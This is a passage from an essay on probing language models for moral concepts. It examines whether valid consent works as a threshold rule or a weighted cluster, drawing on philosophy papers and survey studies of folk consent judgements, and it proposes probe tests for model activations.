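The low rank that Shah and colleagues found fits the first arrangement better, because in the second the kinds of harm have nothing in common. But this is weak evidence, since the shared direction may have come from the Alpaca comparison. Harm probes trained on binary labels can't show which arrangement is right. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83% to 99% for such probes on three benchmarks, and lists finer-grained risk scores as a possible need in real deployments.

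The 18 acts that Jaipersaud and Creager wrote already form a grid of six kinds and three levels, so a researcher could write many versions of each and run the second test on the activations. However, the severe versions overlap across kinds, so a probe could transfer from sabotage to deception just by detecting danger to life. A better grid would keep the kinds separate, with thefts from five dollars to life savings, humiliations from a teasing remark to public disgrace, and injuries from a bruise to paralysis. The levels still wouldn't match exactly across kinds, because someone would have to judge, for example, which theft is as bad as a broken leg.

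## Consent

Many harmful acts would be harmless, or even welcome, if the other person had agreed to them. With consent, driving off in someone's car is borrowing and cutting them open is surgery. Consent is a hard case for the cluster view because it usually either makes an act permissible or doesn't, even though its ingredients, such as how much the person understands, come in degrees.

### The ingredients of valid consent

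A person can say yes without giving consent that counts. Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, calls consent valid if it releases the other person from a duty, and invalid if the act still breaches that duty. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, list five conditions that are widely thought to be necessary and jointly sufficient for valid consent:

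- Competence: the person is able to make the decision.
- Disclosure: the person asking has supplied the relevant information.
- Understanding: the person agreeing has grasped it.
- Voluntariness: the person agrees freely.
- A token of consent, such as a "yes" or a signature.

By this definition, invalid consent is a cluster concept, because any of the five failures is enough and no particular failure is necessary. Valid consent isn't one, because it requires every condition. A patient with severe dementia and a driver who hands over his keys at gunpoint may have nothing in common except that their agreement is invalid. A researcher could therefore find several latents for different ways consent fails, even in a model that follows the textbook definition exactly.

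Most of the conditions can hold to a degree. Under a common American test of competence, patients must be able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for them, and reason about their options. Bromwich and Millum describe Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who has given blood for years and wants to continue. He understands what giving blood involves, but he can't remember how it differs from giving plasma long enough to compare the two. He would therefore fail the test, though few people would say he can't agree to give blood. Under a much more lenient test, he might be allowed to join a risky drug trial that he wrongly believes will cure his leukaemia.

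One remedy is to raise the cut-off as the risk rises. Bromwich and Millum instead divide competence into two rights with different requirements. The power to waive a right requires only that a person can value things, but a claim against others overruling the decision for the person's own good requires that the person can take responsibility for it. Someone with moderate dementia may have the power without the claim.

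Whether consent is valid depends on more than how much information the person has. Suppose Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement, and neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would have refused if she had known. In the earlier paper *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) find it counterintuitive that Courtney's ignorance would make her consent invalid. If Candace had known and lied about it, Courtney would have been equally ignorant, but their account would count her consent as invalid because Candace would have been controlling her decision.

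The source of pressure matters in a similar way. In an interview from the University of Oxford (2026), the philosopher Victor Tadros describes a spectrum from threats at gunpoint to very slight social pressure, and says a good theory would not settle the cases in between like an algorithm. He thinks that badgering someone into saying yes makes their consent invalid, because the person doing it could stop. Consent can more easily be valid when the pressure comes from society at large, which the person asking can't control.

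The legitimacy of the pressure also matters. In one of Dougherty's examples, a coach threatens to drop a player who refuses a steroid test. The player's consent is still valid because the coach is entitled to impose that penalty. A threat with an unloaded gun invalidates consent if the victim believes the threat. A model that tracked only how little people know, or how much pressure they are under, would misclassify both the ski and steroid test examples.

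### Thresholds or a sum

Suppose we can score competence, information and voluntariness from 0 to 1. The textbook definition suggests that consent is valid if each score is at least 0.5, while treating consent as a cluster concept suggests that it is valid if the scores add up to at least 2.

| Patient | Competence | Information | Voluntariness | Threshold rule | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and fully informed, but the surgeon is threatening him | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | Invalid | 2.1, so valid |
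| Tired, half listening and nudged by his family | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Valid | 1.8, so invalid |

The sum lets the first patient's knowledge make up for the threat, which is wrong. Giving voluntariness more weight would fix this case, but no set of weights can reproduce the threshold rule in general. Suppose three patients each score 1 on two ingredients and 0.1 on the third, with a different weak ingredient each time. The threshold rule rejects all three. Any weighted sum that does the same must also reject a patient with their average score of 0.7 on each ingredient, but the threshold rule accepts that patient.

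This is a problem for linear probes, because they compute weighted sums. If each ingredient were simply present or absent, a probe could apply the textbook definition by requiring all three. With graded ingredients, it needs the model to have computed something further, such as the total shortfall:

$$d = \max(0,\, 0.5-c) + \max(0,\, 0.5-i) + \max(0,\, 0.5-v)$$

Here *c*, *i* and *v* are the scores for competence, information and voluntariness. The shortfall *d* is 0 when consent is valid and positive otherwise. For the threatened patient, it is 0.4. A single direction could represent *d*, but because *d* measures a defect in consent, a researcher who looked only for a feature that is active when consent is valid might overlook it.

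### Can consent be partly valid?

Both rules assume that consent is either valid or invalid. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, describe this as part of the standard picture, in which valid consent makes an act permissible by removing a duty. Dougherty has argued for a middle category, partially valid consent. As Bajaj and Tomlin explain it, such consent leaves the act wrong but makes the wrong less serious. Suppose a man pesters his friend until she lends him her car. He may have wronged her, but less seriously than if he had taken the car without asking.

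A defender of the standard picture can accept this verdict and reject the new category. They can argue that the man still had a duty not to take the car, so the consent was invalid, and that breaches of any duty can be more or less serious. On this view, the validity of consent doesn't come in degrees.

Bajaj and Tomlin's own argument is harder to answer in this way. They discuss people who agree to sex because a third party threatens to kill them, but a case about property can have the same structure. A blackmailer tells Ana that he will burn down her house unless her neighbour Ben cuts down her favourite tree. Ana agrees, and Ben knows about the threat. Ben may cut down the tree, though it would have been wrong to do so if Ana had refused. In a second version, the blackmailer demands only that Ana consent, whether or not Ben acts on it. Her agreement is enough to save the house, so Ben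 should not cut down the tree. Ana is under the same pressure in both cases, so it would be odd if her consent were valid in only one.

Bajaj and Tomlin's explanation is that coerced consent weakens Ben's duty without removing it. For example, the duty might have a strength of 10 without consent and 4 with Ana's coerced consent, while the reason to save the house has a strength of 8.

| Case | Duty not to cut | Reason to cut | May Ben cut? |
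|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the tree saves the house, and Ana agrees | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Cutting the tree would save the house, but Ana refuses | 10 | 8 | No |
| Ana's agreement alone saves the house | 4 | 0 | No |

Permission is still all or nothing here, but it comes from comparing two graded quantities, much as Dowty's principle chooses a subject.

The reply about gravity doesn't explain the difference between the first two rows, where Ana's agreement determines whether Ben may act at all. A defender of the standard picture could say instead that her consent is fully valid in the first row. Dougherty takes this view of threats from third parties, if the person sincerely asks for the act. Bajaj and Tomlin object that the blackmailer would then have forced Ana into something fully consensual, which is a poor description of what happened to her. Renzo (2022) proposes two types of consent, "ideal"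 and "defective", instead of a scale.

Researchers could easily mistake a direction for how serious a wrong is for a direction for partial consent. They could tell the two apart by comparing the man who pestered his friend for her car with a stranger who takes a paper clip without asking. The car case should score as the more serious wrong on the first direction, and the paper clip case should score as less consensual on the second.

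### What people count as consent

Philosophers mostly agree that lying about something decisive makes consent invalid, but most other people seem to disagree. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers gave American adults short stories in which one person would agree to something only on a certain condition, and another person, knowing this, gets their agreement by lying about the condition. In one story, Marvin would refuse ankle surgery if he had to pay for it himself, and his doctor falsely tells him that his insurance will cover it. Participants rated whether he had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

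| What the lie was about | Participants | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery: insurance cover | 97 | 67 | 40 |
| Sex: whether the partner was married | 100 | 77 | 27 |
| Police search: what the officers were looking for | 58 | 82 | 25 |
| Research study: its purpose | 51 | 73 | 34 |
| House sale: termites | 48 | 73 | 31 |
| Sex: HIV status, with the virus passed on | 52 | 49 | 42 |

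The participants still thought the liars had done wrong, giving the married man an average of 85 out of 100 for wrongness. A probe for wrongdoing would therefore be a poor guide to what people count as consent.

Answers to the HIV story had a mean of 49 and a standard deviation of 42, which suggests that people disagreed about consent rather than agreeing on half-consent. The standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are. It would be near 0 if everyone had answered about 50, and about 50 if half had answered 0 and half 100. Since it was 42, most people must have answered far from the middle.

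In another experiment, participants thought that someone who operates on or has sex with another person deserves less punishment if he tricked that person into agreeing than if the person never agreed. They therefore gave the deceived person's agreement some moral weight. They didn't treat agreement obtained with threats or intoxicants the same way. They also thought that a lie about a side issue, such as the cost of an operation, undermined consent less than a lie about the nature of the act, such as which operation it is.

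These results are evidence against the textbook definition as an account of the ordinary concept, because participants judged that someone had consented despite lacking decisive information. They don't clearly favour a cluster, though, since either a weighted sum that gives information little weight or a threshold rule that requires only a little information could explain them. For example, the rule might require people to know what kind of act they are agreeing to, but not what they will lose by it.

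A better test would combine problems that people tolerate one at a time, such as a small lie, slight pressure and a couple of drinks. The combination should still count as consent if each problem has its own threshold, but it may not if people add the problems together.

### Having an ability and using it

The evidence for a threshold is stronger for competence. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, asked whether people must actually decide well for their consent to count, or only be able to. (Someone who can multiply 24 by 7 may still guess the answer.) Each of 364 participants read one of nine stories about surgery, sex or letting the police into a home. The surgery stories had three versions of Marvin:

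- Marvin can weigh up his options, and he thinks carefully before saying yes.
- Marvin can weigh up his options, but he says yes without any thought for the risks or for what he really wants.
- Marvin can't weigh up his options, and he says yes just as thoughtlessly.

Participants then rated statements such as "Marvin's 'yes' didn't count as consent" on a seven-point scale. They were less likely to accept the consent as valid when the person lacked the ability to decide, but not when the person had the ability and failed to use it. A second study found the same pattern with more specific abilities, even when the decision was irrational and didn't reflect what the person wanted. In a third study, the person's ability to decide also affected what participants thought other people had a right or a duty to do, even when the act was wrong.

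If participants had used a weighted sum that included careful thought, they would have rated the careful Marvin above the careless one. Instead, they seem to have treated the ability as a requirement and given no extra credit for using it, as a threshold rule predicts. But the surgery stories described the ability as either normal or completely absent, so they couldn't show whether the threshold is sharp. Ratings might fall gradually for people like Medhi, who have some of the ability.

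The careless Marvin is a useful test case for researchers. Participants grouped him with the careful Marvin, who can also weigh up his options, but a latent for careful deliberation would separate the careful Marvin from the other two. To match participants' judgements, a model has to represent what Marvin is capable of, even when his behaviour doesn't show it.

### Do language models share the ordinary concept?

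Language models reproduce part of the human pattern. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three studies of ordinary judgement, including one on consent, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Arbel treated each session with a model as a separate participant. The sessions had no memory of one another, so a model couldn't adjust its answers to match earlier ones.

The consent study compared lies about something important to a person's decision with lies about the essential nature of a transaction. People think the first kind affects the person more but damages consent less, and the models gave the same pattern of answers. A simple rule that more important lies do more damage to consent would have predicted that the first kind damages consent more.

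This evidence comes from the models' answers, so it doesn't show how their activations represent consent. A model with one direction for defective consent could give the same answers as a model with separate features for lies, threats and incapacity. A transfer test could distinguish the two models, as with kinds of deception and harm. A researcher could train a probe on stories in which threats invalidate consent and test it on stories about incapacity. The training stories should also include legitimate threats like the coach's, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting threats.

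Arbel also found that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at judging how much each one matters. The models' numerical ratings can exaggerate some effects and shrink others, so they would be a risky substitute for human ratings when a researcher needs graded labels.

### Which concept of consent?

A researcher has to decide what "consent" means before labelling any stories. When jurors at Bill Cosby's 2018 retrial asked for the legal definition, the judge told them to decide what consent meant to them. Annotators who answer "Did Marvin consent?" without further instructions are in much the same position, so their labels will reflect the ordinary concept. Sommers's stories show how far that concept can differ from legal and moral validity:

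| Story | US law | Most philosophers of consent | Most participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor lies about insurance cover | Invalid | Invalid | Consent |
| Police lie about what they are looking for | Rarely valid | Invalid | Consent |
| A married man says he is single | Valid in most states | Invalid | Consent |

Legal validity also has sharper boundaries than the other two. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists nine criteria for consent, including paying attention and meeting legal requirements such as a minimum age. A person's legal status can change on a birthday even though their ability to make decisions hardly does. A feature for legal validity might therefore be nearly binary where the law sets an exact limit, but it would have to vary between areas of law and between states.

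A researcher labeling examples for moral validity has to choose a theory first, because philosophers disagree about whether validity comes in degrees. The best labels for the ordinary concept are the full spread of people's answers. The choice of concept also determines what counts as a mistake. A detector that classifies Marvin's agreement to the surgery as consent is wrong about the law but matches the answer given by most of the people Sommers asked.
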